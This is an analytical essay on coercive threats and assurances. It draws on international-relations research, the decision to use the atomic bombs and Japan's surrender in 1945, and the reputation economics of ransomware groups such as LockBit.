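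This left 210 episodes, about 2.5 a year. They cluster in the late 1930s, when Germany and Japan were expanding, and include the Soviet threats of 1939 against Finland and the three Baltic states. Targets complied in full 87 times, or 41.4 percent. Downes drew a figure of 35 percent from five studies, and part of the difference comes from how scholars count. An earlier collection by Petersen treated every war between states as a failed compellent threat, even where the attacker had made no demand beforehand, as when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973.

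| Threats from | Episodes | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| A challenger that spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 36.2% |
| A challenger that spent less | 47 | 59.6% |
| A nuclear-armed challenger against a non-nuclear target | 33 | 18.2% |
| A challenger without that advantage | 177 | 45.8% |
| A challenger that moved troops or staged manoeuvres | 162 | 50.0% |
| A challenger that did neither | 48 | 12.5% |
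| A democracy | 65 | 40.0% |
| Any other kind of government | 145 | 42.1% |

The stronger challengers did worse, as Sechser's theory predicts. The figures also support Fearon's idea of sunk costs, since threats backed by a visible military move succeeded four times as often as threats without one. They give little support to the idea that democratic leaders gain an advantage by tying their hands in public. Beardsley and Asal found that states with superior nuclear forces tend to win crises, and Sechser does not resolve the conflict between the two results.

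These percentages don't show what would happen if a given state made a threat, because states choose their targets and their moments. A weak state presumably makes a demand of a stronger one only when it has a special reason for confidence, so its threats should succeed more often than if it made them at random. A strong state frightens some of its neighbours into compliance without making a threat. Those successes are not counted, which leaves only the targets that had already decided to ignore its power. Troop movements raise a similar problem. Governments move troops when they care most about the outcome, and the target may be responding to that determination, which it could have learned of in other ways.

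Sechser presents the comparisons as first checks that would need proper statistical models to support them. Other researchers have found success rates of 59 and 50 percent for threats meant to protect an ally. This suggests that compellence is harder than deterrence, but Sechser cautions that the two kinds of threat arise in different circumstances.

The dataset records what the challenger demanded, whether it moved or used forces, and what the target did, but not how the challenger had treated earlier targets. Researchers would have to add that history case by case before they could test whether coercers with no track record do worse.

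### Do leaders look at the past at all?

Scholars of international relations disagree about how much a state's record of threats matters. Jonathan Mercer's *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) examines how European statesmen explained one another's behaviour in the crises before the First World War. It starts from a psychological finding that people tend to attribute behaviour they dislike to character and behaviour they welcome to circumstances. A rival that stands firm therefore seems stubborn by nature, while one that backs down seems to have had no choice, so its opponents do not expect it to back down next time.

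Mercer was writing mainly about resolve, but his argument also applies to promises. Other targets dislike seeing a coercer punish those who refuse, so punishment should earn it a reputation for harshness. They welcome seeing it spare those who submit, but will attribute that restraint to the coercer's circumstances at the time. If Mercer is right, a new coercer could build a reputation for punishing refusal much faster than one for sparing those who submit.

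Daryl Press's *Calculating Credibility* (2005) examines records of what leaders and their advisers said to each other during crises, including German discussions of Britain and France before the Second World War and American and British discussions of the Soviet Union over Berlin. When they judged a threat, they talked mostly about whether the other side could carry it out without unacceptable losses and how much it had at stake. Khrushchev set deadlines over Berlin and let them pass, yet Western officials went on taking his threats seriously.

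Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo (2015) instead used statistics on large numbers of disputes, and found that states that had backed down faced more challenges afterwards. They criticise the case studies on the grounds that much of a reputation's effect comes before a crisis starts, when it influences who dares to begin one. Once the crisis is under way, advisers discuss what is new and may hardly mention a record that everyone already knows. Mark Crescenzi, whose work Cebul and colleagues summarise, found that states with violent pasts were more likely to get into further military disputes.

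Press could see leaders' reasoning only in a few famous crises, and only where someone had written it down. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo covered far more cases but could not see how leaders reasoned. A state that backs down may also be weak in ways their data do not capture, and weak states attract challenges whether or not anybody remembers their last retreat. Both findings can be true if reputation mainly affects the decision to start a dispute, and power and stakes mainly affect judgements during one.

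On Press's account, having no record does little to weaken a newcomer's threats, because targets judge what it can do and how much it wants what it demands. A coercer that can show both will be believed. Demonstrations matter because they prove capability, which fits the fact that towns in Transoxiana yielded once they knew the main Mongol army had come. If Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo are right, a newcomer also has to worry about its first few encounters, because backing down in one invites others to test it.

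### Testing a promise of restraint

Most of this dispute concerns whether a coercer will punish, and much less research asks whether targets believe it will stop making demands. In a later study of threats between states, which Cebul and colleagues describe, Sechser found that targets were more likely to resist a challenger that was nearby, could send its forces far from home, or had attacked them before. All three make further demands more likely. He acknowledged that he could not show directly that fear of such demands caused the resistance.

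Cebul and colleagues tried to show this with an experiment. In March 2018 they gave a nationally representative online sample of 1,028 Americans a story set in 2025. In the story, China demands that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkaku Islands. China says it looks forward to peaceful relations but threatens "active measures" if the United States refuses. Experts in the story take this to mean provocations against American forces in the region. The respondents had to advise the US government.

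The researchers varied two details at random. The first was whether the United States or China had military superiority in the region. The second was whether China had kept to a deal it made with Vietnam five years earlier over another group of islands, or had pressed Vietnam for more. Respondents then judged how likely China was to act against American forces if Washington refused, and even if Washington gave way. They also said how firmly the United States should resist.

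| Effect on | Scale | China stronger than the United States | China kept its deal with Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in China's threat | 0 to 4 | +0.40 | no clear effect |
| Belief in China's assurance | 0 to 4 | −0.18 | +0.34 |
| Willingness to resist the demand | four steps, from accepting to rejecting at all costs | −0.18 | −0.29 |

Power made China's threat more believable and its assurance less believable. The first effect was larger in this scenario, so a stronger China met less resistance overall. The record with Vietnam increased respondents' belief in the assurance but did not change their belief in the threat, and it made them an estimated 13 percent or so less willing to resist. This record helped China about equally whether China was the stronger or the weaker side.

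The effects are modest. The record with Vietnam accounted for only about 2 percent of the variation in how much people trusted China's assurance. The respondents were also ordinary citizens reading a short story, with nothing of their own at risk. Cebul and colleagues argue that officials think further ahead than the public and so should care more about assurances, and their results held up among the respondents who most resembled officials. But officials would also have many other signs of Chinese intentions, so one line about Vietnam might count for less with them.

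The experiment compared a coercer that had kept its word with one that had broken it, but did not include a version in which China had no history. A coercer without a past probably falls somewhere between the two, but the experiment does not show where. It does suggest that keeping one bargain with a different target can make a difference, which counts against the idea that observers always dismiss restraint as a product of circumstances. A new coercer might therefore gain more from visibly sparing its first compliant target than from punishing its first defiant one, provided no one doubts that it has the means to carry out its threats.

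### The assurance dilemma

Pauly thinks threats and assurances usually work against each other, because the steps a coercer takes to make its threat believable also make its promise not to act if the target complies less believable. He calls this the assurance dilemma. An army on the border is good evidence that an invasion will follow a refusal, but the army would also be there if the invasion were coming anyway. Pauly cites studies that put the success rate of American threats at 18, 29 or 31 percent, depending on how one counts, and argues that the United States has trouble coercing weak countries because of its strength.

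His evidence comes from four attempts to make governments give up nuclear weapons programmes, in South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran. He used government archives, recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings, inspectors' reports and interviews with officials who took part. Each case lasted for years, so he could check whether a government's concessions followed stronger threats or better assurances. He found that they more often followed better assurances.

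Pauly gives three reasons why a target might expect punishment after complying, even from a coercer that is sincere.

One reason a target may doubt that conceding will bring relief is that the coercer has tied several demands to one punishment. South African leaders in the 1980s believed that signing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would not lift the sanctions against them, because their opponents also wanted an end to apartheid. Iraq destroyed its banned weapons programme after the Gulf War but never fully disclosed it. Its leaders came to believe that nothing they did would end the sanctions. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", and he chose defiance. A coercer can reduce this doubt by attaching a separate punishment to each demand, so that a partial concession brings partial relief.

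A coercer's allies or domestic rivals may also carry out the punishment on their own. When a British garrison surrendered Fort William Henry in 1757, the French general promised it a safe retreat. His Native allies had travelled hundreds of miles for plunder, felt cheated by the terms and attacked the column as it left. Cortés faced a similar risk with his Tlaxcalan allies, who had their own quarrel with Cholula. The coercer has to show that it controls such partners or keep them out of the bargain.

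The last danger lies in what the concession reveals. A government that admits to a secret programme may convince its opponents that it is worse than they thought. Before Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, American and British officials privately showed the Libyans how much they already knew, so that Muammar Qaddafi would not be confessing to anything new.

Eight years later British and American aircraft helped to overthrow Qaddafi. Iran still accepted a similar bargain in 2015, when it agreed to limit its nuclear programme. In *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the concluding chapter of his book, Pauly takes this as evidence that a bad reputation for keeping promises hurts a coercer but that other signals can make up for it. In Iran's case, the Obama administration had separated its nuclear demands from its complaints about missiles and foreign policy, and Israel had decided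 against air strikes of its own. The United States later withdrew from the agreement.

Iran's decision to scale back its weapons work in 2003, after the American invasion of Iraq, fits the theory less neatly, because nobody had tried to reassure it. Pauly replies that the concession was only partial, that Iran moved some of the work underground, and that a target will accept a larger risk of being punished anyway when the threatened harm is worse. The reply is reasonable, and the compliance rule gives the same result when H, the threatened harm, grows. But a theory that allows severe threats to make up for missing assurances is harder to disprove, and four cases, all about nuclear weapons, can't show how often severe threats do so.

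Pauly's remedies are still the most useful part of his argument for a new coercer, because none of them requires a track record. A newcomer can make a single clear demand, attach a single punishment to it, and show the target what it already knows. Proving that it controls its own side is harder for a newcomer, since outsiders may not know who gives the orders.

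## The atomic bombs of August 1945

By the summer of 1945, Japan's leaders knew that the United States was willing to destroy their cities. American bombers had already burned out much of Tokyo, Osaka, Nagoya and Kobe with ordinary bombs. According to Hasegawa's *The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion* (2007), incendiary raids killed more than 10,000 people in the eleven days between the Allies' last ultimatum and the attack on Hiroshima. Although the United States had a long track record as a coercer, it had none with the atomic bomb, which Japan's leaders did not know it possessed.

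### A warning, a demonstration or an attack

In May and June, American officials and scientists argued about how to reveal the bomb. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, chaired the Interim Committee, which advised the president on it. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005) reproduces many of the documents from this debate. On 31 May the committee's members said they wanted the "greatest psychological effect" and agreed that the best target was a vital war plant with many workers, closely surrounded by their houses. They also recommended attacking without prior warning.

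Some of the scientists who had worked on the bomb disagreed. On 11 June, *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) proposed exploding it on a desert or a barren island in front of representatives of all the United Nations, as the wartime allies called themselves. If those countries and the American public then approved, the United States could use the bomb on Japan, perhaps after an ultimatum to surrender or to evacuate a certain region. The scientists doubted that the first bombs would break Japan's will, because these would be fairly small and ordinary raids would already have burned the largest cities.

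Franck and colleagues were mainly concerned with assuring other countries, above all the Soviet Union, rather than Japan. After the war, the United States would need those countries to trust it in an agreement to ban atomic weapons. Franck and colleagues thought that few would trust a country that had built such a weapon in secret and used it without warning. Stimson was also thinking of Moscow, but he expected the bomb to give Washington leverage there, and in his diary he called it a "master card". He and Franck's group were therefore judging a demonstration by different standards.

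Stimson's committee asked four leading physicists for their opinion. On 16 June, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) replied in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* that "we can propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war", and added that they had no special competence in political or military problems. Their two-page reply does not explain why a demonstration would fail, but Stimson and Arthur Compton, one of the four, gave reasons after the war. Their reasons included the risk that an announced demonstration would be a dud, which would be worse than no demonstration, and that the Americans had too few bombs to spare one. Compton also recalled fears that the Japanese would interfere with the test or move American prisoners to the site, and he doubted that an explosion on neutral ground would impress Japan's military leaders.

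A dud would have mattered mainly if the Americans had announced the bomb beforehand, because the failure would then have given Japan a reason to disbelieve the next threat. A successful test in New Mexico on 16 July reduced the risk of a dud for one of the two designs, but the Hiroshima bomb used the other, which nobody had exploded before.

The Americans had only two bombs ready in early August. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, expected to have a third some time after 17 August and more than ten by the end of November. A demonstration would therefore have used up half the stock. Japanese leaders might have inferred from it that the Americans had bombs to spare, since a coercer with only two would be unlikely to use one on a demonstration. They might equally have concluded that the Americans were reluctant to use the bomb on people.

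Other officials wanted to warn Japan. Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the navy and a member of the Interim Committee, argued on 27 June for a warning, so that the United States could keep its position as a "great humanitarian nation". By some later accounts, John McCloy, one of Stimson's assistant secretaries, had already suggested to President Truman that the United States let Japan keep its emperor as a constitutional monarch and, if that offer failed, reveal that it had the bomb. James Byrnes, who soon became secretary of state, opposed any deal.

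In the end the Allies gave only a general warning. In the Potsdam Declaration of 26 July they demanded that Japan's armed forces surrender unconditionally and threatened "prompt and utter destruction", without mentioning an atomic bomb. Japanese leaders could easily take this to mean more conventional bombing. Prime Minister Kantaro Suzuki said Japan could only ignore the declaration.

The American air force already had orders by then to drop the first bomb on one of four cities and deliver others as soon as they were ready. The orders did not require it to wait for Japan's response to the first one. The historian Barton Bernstein argues that Truman and his advisers did not look for alternatives because they took it for granted that the bomb was a legitimate weapon.

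### What Japan's leaders believed, and when

Two hopes kept Japan fighting. The foreign minister, Shigenori Togo, was trying to get the Soviet Union, still neutral towards Japan, to mediate a peace. The army hoped to win better terms by fighting a decisive battle when the Americans landed. Any change of policy needed a unanimous vote of the Supreme War Council, an inner cabinet of six men. According to American Heritage, Togo was the only civilian among them.

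The Americans bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and killed at least 70,000 people immediately. The next day, Togo told the cabinet that the Americans were calling the weapon an atomic bomb and threatening to drop more unless Japan made peace. The army minister, Korechika Anami, dismissed the announcement as propaganda, and the army wanted to wait for the results of its own investigation. The cabinet agreed to wait and decided to protest through the Red Cross and the Swiss. Hasegawa notes that most of the ministers already thought the bomb was probably atomic.

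According to the National WWII Museum's *To Bear the Unbearable*, navy leaders accepted that the Americans might have used an atomic bomb, but said they could not have more, or that any others would be less powerful. Japan's own atomic programme had taught senior officers how hard it was to produce the material for a bomb. Torashiro Kawabe, the army's deputy chief of staff, later said he too had known enough about the subject to think even the Americans could not make many bombs.

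The physicist Yoshio Nishina went to Hiroshima with other investigators. His report that the bomb was atomic reached Suzuki on the evening of 8 August, and Suzuki ordered a meeting of the Supreme War Council for the next morning. Earlier on 8 August, Emperor Hirohito had told Togo that the new weapon made it less and less possible to continue the war. He wanted it to end soon, though he still spoke of bargaining for better conditions.

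Tokyo learned at about four in the morning on 9 August that the Soviet Union had declared war and was invading Manchuria, which Japan controlled. The council met that morning and was still arguing when news came that the Americans had bombed Nagasaki, where at least 39,000 people died immediately. Hasegawa says the news had no effect on the discussion.

Neither the council nor the full cabinet could agree on terms. One side would accept the Potsdam Declaration if the imperial house survived. The other, which included Anami and the chiefs of the army and navy staffs, also demanded that the Allies not occupy Japan and that Japan disarm its own forces and hold any war crimes trials itself. Late that night, the emperor chose the single condition. The final wording went further than Togo had intended, because it ruled out any demand that "prejudices the prerogatives of His Majesty as a sovereign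 ruler".

Truman received the offer on 10 August and ordered a halt to the atomic bombing. The American reply neither accepted nor openly rejected the condition. It made the emperor subject to the Allied supreme commander, but was vague enough for Hirohito to encourage the belief that the Japanese could decide his future role themselves. The military chiefs told him that accepting it would make Japan virtually a "slave nation", while Suzuki found "dim hope in the dark" in the reply's wording. The cabinet was deadlocked again on 13 August, and the next day the emperor decided to accept the reply. That night army officers tried and failed to seize the recording of his surrender announcement, and the country heard it on 15 August.

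### What a new weapon has to prove

A new weapon coerces only if the target believes that it works, that the coercer has more, and that the coercer will use them. Different evidence settled each point for Japan's leaders.

The ruins of Hiroshima and a report by Nishina, a scientist they trusted, convinced Japan's leaders that the weapon worked. Truman's announcement was not enough by itself, as Anami's reaction shows. Kawabe recalled that most of the army did not at first realise that the bomb was atomic and learned only gradually what it had done. This supports the American officials who doubted that an explosion on an empty island would impress Japan. But Nishina confirmed that the bomb was atomic within two days of the attack. If the Americans had invited him to a demonstration, he could perhaps have told his government that the weapon worked before any city was destroyed.

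The Americans had threatened to drop more atomic bombs, but a country with only one would have said the same, so the threat was not evidence of how many they had. The attack on Nagasaki proved that a second bomb existed, which counted against the navy's belief that there could be no more. It gave little evidence of how fast the Americans could make others. Soemu Toyoda, the chief of the navy staff, said after the war that he had not thought they could drop atomic bombs "at frequent intervals", partly because the material was so hard to get. Groves's schedule shows that he was partly right.

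Anami, by contrast, said after Nagasaki that the Americans might have more than 100 atomic bombs and that Tokyo might be next. He still wanted to fight on, and Hasegawa finds that his claim changed nobody's position. Ministers on both sides of the debate had evidently based their positions on something other than the size of the American stockpile.

Toyoda had also thought that world opinion would restrain the Americans from using the bomb again. But they had been burning Japan's cities for months, and they bombed Nagasaki three days after Hiroshima. In his radio address on 15 August, Suzuki said it was evident that the enemy would go on using the bomb.

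Truman was less certain than Suzuki supposed. He had told his cabinet on 10 August that the thought of killing "all those kids" troubled him, and the army could not drop another bomb without his express authority. But *Washington Embassy Telegram 5599 to Foreign Office, 14 August 1945, Top Secret* (2017), a British telegram in the National Security Archive, describes him weighing a third atomic attack hours before he learned of the surrender. The American record made the threat more believable than Truman's intentions that week justified, whereas a coercer unknown to Japan would have had to use the bomb to prove its will.

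### The bombs, the Soviet Union and the emperor

Historians disagree about whether any of this made Japan surrender. Sadao Asada gives most weight to the bombs. He argues that they surprised Japan's leaders and threatened the Japanese people with extinction, whereas the army had expected a Soviet attack, and that attack hit Manchuria rather than Japan itself. He also points out that Suzuki had already decided to discuss ending the war when he heard of the Soviet invasion.

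Richard Frank, who calls the Soviet attack "significant but not decisive", emphasises what the bomb did to the army's plans. In December 1945, Suzuki told American interrogators that the council had expected the Americans to land. After the atomic bomb, it believed they would no longer need to, so Japan would have no chance to inflict the losses that were supposed to win it better terms. On this view, the bomb mattered more because it took away Japan's means of resisting than because of the harm it did.

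Hasegawa thinks the Soviet attack mattered more than the atomic bombs. After the cabinet meeting on 7 August, Togo sent his ambassador in Moscow an urgent telegram telling him to get an answer about mediation. This suggests that the Hiroshima bomb had made the policy of seeking Soviet mediation more urgent without changing it. The Soviet attack ended that policy overnight. Hasegawa also questions whether the army thought the bomb had made its plans useless. In a report that September, army planners said the Americans would have found it very hard to use the bomb where the two armies were close together. Yet on 13 August, American planners were discussing how to use atomic bombs to support a landing, so the Japanese planners may have been too confident.

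He believes that Japan's leaders were prepared to sacrifice millions more lives to preserve the imperial system, and that the deaths in Hiroshima worried them mainly because they might cause a popular revolt. If he is right, only a small part of the harm the bomb did counted in their decision, and American officials who expected mass death to persuade them had misjudged them. A Soviet occupation threatened the throne directly. On 13 August, Suzuki argued against waiting any longer because the Soviet Union would take Hokkaido, Japan's northern island, as well as Manchuria and Korea. "We must end the war when we can deal with the United States," he said.

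The emperor's position also explains why the terms of surrender mattered. Threats alone could not work on leaders who expected surrender to destroy what they were fighting to keep. The American reply of 10 August eased this assurance problem only a little. Hasegawa argues that an explicit promise of a constitutional monarchy would have brought surrender two or three days earlier. He also thinks that if the Allies had made this promise in July, with Stalin signing alongside Truman, the war might have ended without the bombs.

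Hasegawa admits that Japan's army would still have insisted on its other three conditions, and the historian Herbert Bix doubts that an earlier promise about the emperor would have been enough. Hasegawa also claims that American leaders left the promise out so that Japan would refuse and they could use the bomb. This claim is more controversial, and Frank rejects it in *Racing the Enemy Roundtable*.

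Historians have also tried to separate the causes by asking whether Japan would have surrendered before the planned American invasion on 1 November if some of these events had not happened. The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey (1946), which questioned Japanese leaders after the war, concluded that Japan would have surrendered by then even without the bombs or the Soviet attack. Its researchers could not question Togo, who was awaiting trial, or Anami, who had killed himself on the morning of the surrender.

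| What happens in August | Would Japan have surrendered before 1 November? |
|---|---|
| No atomic bombs and no Soviet attack | The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey thought so; Bernstein and Hasegawa reply that its own evidence points the other way |
| Soviet attack only | Hasegawa: almost certainly. Bernstein: far more likely than not. Asada: possibly not |
| Atomic bombs only | Hasegawa: probably not. Koichi Kido, the emperor's closest adviser, whom Asada cites: yes |

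These answers are informed guesses, because the causes came so close together. Only Hiroshima acted alone, and for less than three days. Hasegawa points out that the council did not meet in that time but met at once when the Soviet Union attacked. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Nishina's report did not reach Suzuki until the evening of 8 August. When Suzuki then asked for a meeting to be held the next morning, no one in Tokyo knew of the invasion. Without a Soviet attack, the council might have voted to surrender after another week, or it might have gone on waiting for Moscow. Kawabe, who was at army headquarters at the time, said the shocks had come so quickly that he could not say which was more decisive.

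The same difficulty applies to Nagasaki. The historian Robert Maddox argues that the second bomb was necessary because hardliners could have explained away the first. Bernstein and Martin Sherwin think it could have been avoided, since Hiroshima and the Soviet attack would have been enough to bring surrender. The second bomb showed that the United States had more than one, but Japan's leaders were already discussing surrender when they heard of it, and there is no sign that it changed anyone's mind.

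The leaders chose their reasons to suit their listeners, so their later statements do not settle the question either. In his broadcast to the public, the emperor mentioned a "new and most cruel bomb" but not the Soviet Union. Two days later he told the soldiers and sailors that the Soviet entry made it reckless to go on, and did not mention the bomb. Frank relies on the first statement and Hasegawa on the second.

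Some of those who wanted peace were glad to have such reasons to surrender. On 12 August the navy minister, Mitsumasa Yonai, said that the bombs and the Soviet attack were "in a way a godsend". He had long wanted to end the war because he feared unrest at home, and now Japan could surrender without admitting that fear. Schelling thought compellence was hard partly because the target has to give way in public. The new weapon let Japan's leaders explain the surrender without blaming their own conduct of the war, which another month of ordinary air raids probably would not have done.

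## Ransomware groups: how a new extortionist gets paid

Unlike Japan's leaders in 1945, who had years of experience of the country threatening them, a company hit by ransomware may never have heard of its attackers. They break into its computers, encrypt its files so that nobody can read them without a secret key, and demand money for the key. *To pay or not*, by Cartwright, Hernandez-Castro and Cartwright, treats this as a form of kidnapping in which the files are the hostage. Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026) reports that 42 of the 117 ransomware brands that claimed a victim between July and September 2026 had not claimed one before.

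Locking files is the older kind of extortion, dating back to 1989. A company with good backups can restore its files and ignore the demand, so many groups also copy the data first and threaten to publish it. Some now skip the encryption and only steal data. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (2026), the two most active groups, The Gentlemen and Qilin, have both done this. Skipping encryption is quicker and lets one group attack many victims at once.

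A victim has a reason to pay only if it believes that the harm is real and that payment will end it. When files are locked, the victim can see the harm. In the rule v < (p − q) × H, a victim without backups is almost certain to suffer if it refuses, so p is close to 1 and only q, the chance of suffering even after paying, is in doubt. When data is stolen, both p and q are in doubt, because copying leaves the original files unchanged. Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues (2023) note that victims struggle to find out whether attackers took their data. Some have logs of which files the intruders opened, but others do not.

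### Samples and lists of victims

A group without a record can use the victim's own files to prove what it can do. Many groups offer to decrypt one or two files for free to show that they have a working key. A group whose program had destroyed the data could not do this. To prove a theft, the group sends or publishes a few of the stolen documents. Unlike a demonstration of the atomic bomb in 1945, these samples use up almost none of a group's resources and leave it with nearly all of its hold over the victim.

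Most groups that steal data run a leak site, a public web page where they name victims and publish the data of those who refuse to pay. The page puts pressure on the victims it names and warns later ones. N0n, a group first seen in September 2026, claimed more victims in November than any other, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Hit Record Monthly High in November* (2026). It often posts only a victim's industry and country at first and adds the name a week later, as it did with the British retailer Next. The victim thus sees the group carry out the first, mild part of its threat while there is still time to pay.

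Leak sites are poor evidence of an attack because a group can list any name. Groups claimed 1,122 attacks that November, and by early December victims had confirmed 74. Many real victims keep quiet, so the gap does not show how many claims were false. IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA Faces Hack Claim From the Gentlemen Ransomware Gang* describes a listing with a countdown of about 234 hours but no sample of the data, so outsiders could not judge the claim. The Gentlemen already faced allegations of exaggerating its numbers and reusing old stolen data. Help Net Security's *Ransomware access brokers are moving their deals off public forums* (2026) cites researchers who expect such claims to become routine in 2027.

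Leak sites also show future victims which threats a group carried out but not which promises it kept, because victims that pay usually stay off the list or disappear from it.

Even a victim that believes the threat may expect the group to settle for less. Hernandez-Castro, Cartwright and Stepanova, in *Economic Analysis of Ransomware* (2017), show that criminals earn most when they can make one final offer, and argue that only a reputation for toughness makes victims believe an offer is final. One of their examples, a program called Jigsaw, suggests how a newcomer could manage without that reputation. It erased some of the victim's files every hour and all of them after 72 hours. Jigsaw worked as a commitment device because it did this automatically, so the victim did not need to know anything about the people behind it.

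### Returning files and deleting copies

A victim that pays for a key soon finds out whether it works, and can tell others if it does not. Returning files takes work, including matching the payment to the right victim, sending the key and helping people whose files will not open (Cartwright and Cartwright, 2019, *Ransomware and Reputation*). Some groups therefore run something like a customer help desk. CryptoLocker and CryptoWall, two early ransomware programs, had a good reputation for returning files, and WannaCry had a bad one.

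A promise to delete stolen data is much harder to check, because nobody can prove that no other copy exists. One group, asked for proof during a negotiation, replied that it had a reputation to worry about and offered a list of the files and a video of their deletion, though the video could show at most that one copy was gone.

The two promises also differ in how much leverage the criminals keep after payment. Once the victim has unlocked its files, the group must break in again to renew that threat. A group that keeps a copy of the data can demand more money at any time, which is Schelling's problem of the second mile.

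### When it pays to keep the promise

Cartwright and Cartwright modelled a criminal who attacks a new victim in each period. He demands a ransom, the victim decides whether to pay, and he then decides whether to return the files. The victim pays if the ransom is less than the value of the files multiplied by the probability she assigns to getting them back. The model is related to the chain-store game, but the criminal needs a reputation for honesty as well as a threat.

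Suppose victims' files are worth anything from nothing to £1,000, with every value equally likely, and returning them costs the criminal £10. If victims trust him completely, his best ransom is £505. Just under half of them will pay, so each future attack earns him about £245 on average. If a single broken promise would end all trust in him, keeping the files saves him £10 now but loses him about £245 from every later attack. He should return the files unless he values money from the next attack at less than about 4 percent of the same money today. Cartwright and Cartwright give 2 percent for this example because their calculation leaves out the victims who refuse.

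Real victims are less strict. In another version of the model, they look at the last n people who paid and ask what share got their files back. If n is 100, cheating one person reduces later victims' confidence to 99 percent. The criminal then has to charge each of the next 100 payers about £5 less, which adds up to roughly one whole ransom. A patient criminal will therefore return the files if doing so costs £10. But if it costs £100 and he cares much less about later income, he does best in the simulations by never returning them, because he makes his money before people learn that he cheats. The exception is when victims look only at the last two payers.

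The result changes completely if victims cannot tell one group from another. Returning one victim's files then has almost no effect on what the next victim expects, so the criminal gains nothing by doing it. If every group reasons this way, victims should eventually stop paying. Cartwright and Cartwright cite a 2018 survey in which victims who paid recovered their data about half the time, and suggest that the real world lies between the two extremes. They note that the survey cannot show whether some groups always returned files and others never did, or whether the same groups did both. The figure is also old and covers only the return of files.

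The model does not cover stolen data, but its logic suggests that a group gains no reputation from deleting its copies, because victims cannot see whether it has done so. A group that finds deletion a nuisance, or thinks the data might be useful later, therefore has no reason to keep its word unless a broken promise is likely to be discovered. *Ransomware Negotiation* (2025) suggests that a blockchain, or a trusted third party such as an insurer, could keep an accurate record of how attackers behave. That might help show whether groups return files, but an insurer could not see a hidden copy either.

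The first payment is the hardest for a newcomer to get. In an appendix, Cartwright and Cartwright consider victims who think a new criminal might be the kind who always returns files. If a dishonest criminal is impatient enough, he cheats the first person who pays. Everybody then knows he is dishonest, so the first payer has taken the risk for all the later victims.

### Borrowed names and the pirate flag

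A new criminal can avoid much of this difficulty by working under a name that victims already know. In ransomware-as-a-service, a brand's operators supply the software and the leak site, and affiliates carry out the attacks in return for most of the ransom, usually 70 to 80 percent. The founder of The Gentlemen appears to have run a leading affiliate crew at Qilin until a dispute over unpaid money, and then drew former colleagues to his own brand by offering 90 percent. He may have had to offer more partly because a new brand's name is worth less, although the dispute also gave affiliates a reason to leave.

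Pirates in the early eighteenth century similarly promised to kill crews that resisted and spare those that surrendered. Leeson (2010), in *Pirational choice*, argues that merchant crews could tell which kind of attacker they faced by the pirates' black flag, the Jolly Roger. Spanish coast guards also seized merchant ships, but they were supposed to spare prisoners, so resisting them was less dangerous. One captain's crew said they would fight Spaniards but not pirates, and abandoned ship when the attacker turned out to be the pirate Blackbeard. Pirates already faced hanging, so flying the flag added little risk for them, but a coast guard that flew it could lose its legal protection.

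The flag's success attracted imitators, including some of the coast guards. One pirate crew of five men made a black flag and joked that it was as good as fifty more men. Weak crews that lost fights would have made the flag less frightening, so stronger crews added their own designs, such as skeletons and hourglasses. Leeson thinks weak crews did not copy these designs because there were only about 2,000 pirates, most of them connected to three captains, and anyone who copied a design would probably have been caught.

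Ransomware groups are anonymous, which makes it harder for them to protect their names. In September 2026 attackers calling themselves ShinyHunters reportedly broke into the leak site of a rival, Cl0p, and researchers questioned whether they were really ShinyHunters. Anonymity also makes it easy for a group to drop a bad name. Sophos' *Operation Cronos continues* describes how the Russian group Evil Corp changed its ransomware several times after American sanctions in 2019 made it effectively illegal for American companies to pay it. It probably did this so that victims would not realise whom they were paying. A member of the group later worked as an affiliate of LockBit, a much larger brand.

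A group that can start again under another name loses little by breaking a promise, which weakens the argument that criminals will protect their reputations. But the renamed group then has to win trust as a newcomer or borrow someone else's reputation.

### LockBit after the police operation

LockBit was responsible for a quarter of ransomware attacks in 2023–24, according to the National Crime Agency's *Operation Cronos*, and had 194 affiliates. In February 2024 the agency, which investigates serious crime in Britain, took over LockBit's systems with the FBI and other police forces, and they used its leak site to publish what they had learned about the group. The agency's *International investigation disrupts the world’s most harmful cyber crime group* reported that the systems still held data from victims who had paid.

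In May the police named LockBit's leader as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian, and the National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* reported that the group did not routinely delete data after payment. Many victims had also received faulty decryption tools and no help with them. After an attack on a children's hospital in December 2022, LockBit had apologised, provided a free decryption tool and said it had expelled the affiliate responsible, but he stayed, created 127 more attacks and negotiated with 50 victims. In October the police added that LockBit's administration panel recorded no deletions of victims' data since 2022. According to *Did LockBit really delete your data if you paid them?* (2024), even the affiliates had not known this. An affiliate could therefore have promised deletion in good faith.

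The police wanted to discredit LockBit, so their account is not neutral, but they had the group's own records. Their findings do not show that LockBit published the data of victims who had paid. Some of these victims may have got the silence they paid for, but they had no guarantee that it would last.

LockBit's active affiliates fell to 69 by May 2024, and its monthly attacks in Britain fell by 73 percent. It filled its new leak site with old victims and other groups' attacks. It was quiet after October 2024, but Trellix reports that it resumed activity that December. In 2025 a leak exposed its database, and Techzine's *2025 was a new record year for ransomware* reports that it fell out of the ten most active groups that year.

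LockBit then tried to come back as LockBit 5.0, with more than 110 claims in December 2025. LeMagIT's *Ransomware : comment LockBit met en scène son retour* (2026) found that only 48 appeared to be new, though at least one recent attack, on a company that runs school catering in Milan, was real. ITWeb's *Q1 2026 ransomware report* (2026) counted 163 listed victims in the first quarter of 2026, enough to put LockBit back among the leading groups. The number fell in each of the next two quarters, and by the autumn LockBit was out of the top ten again.

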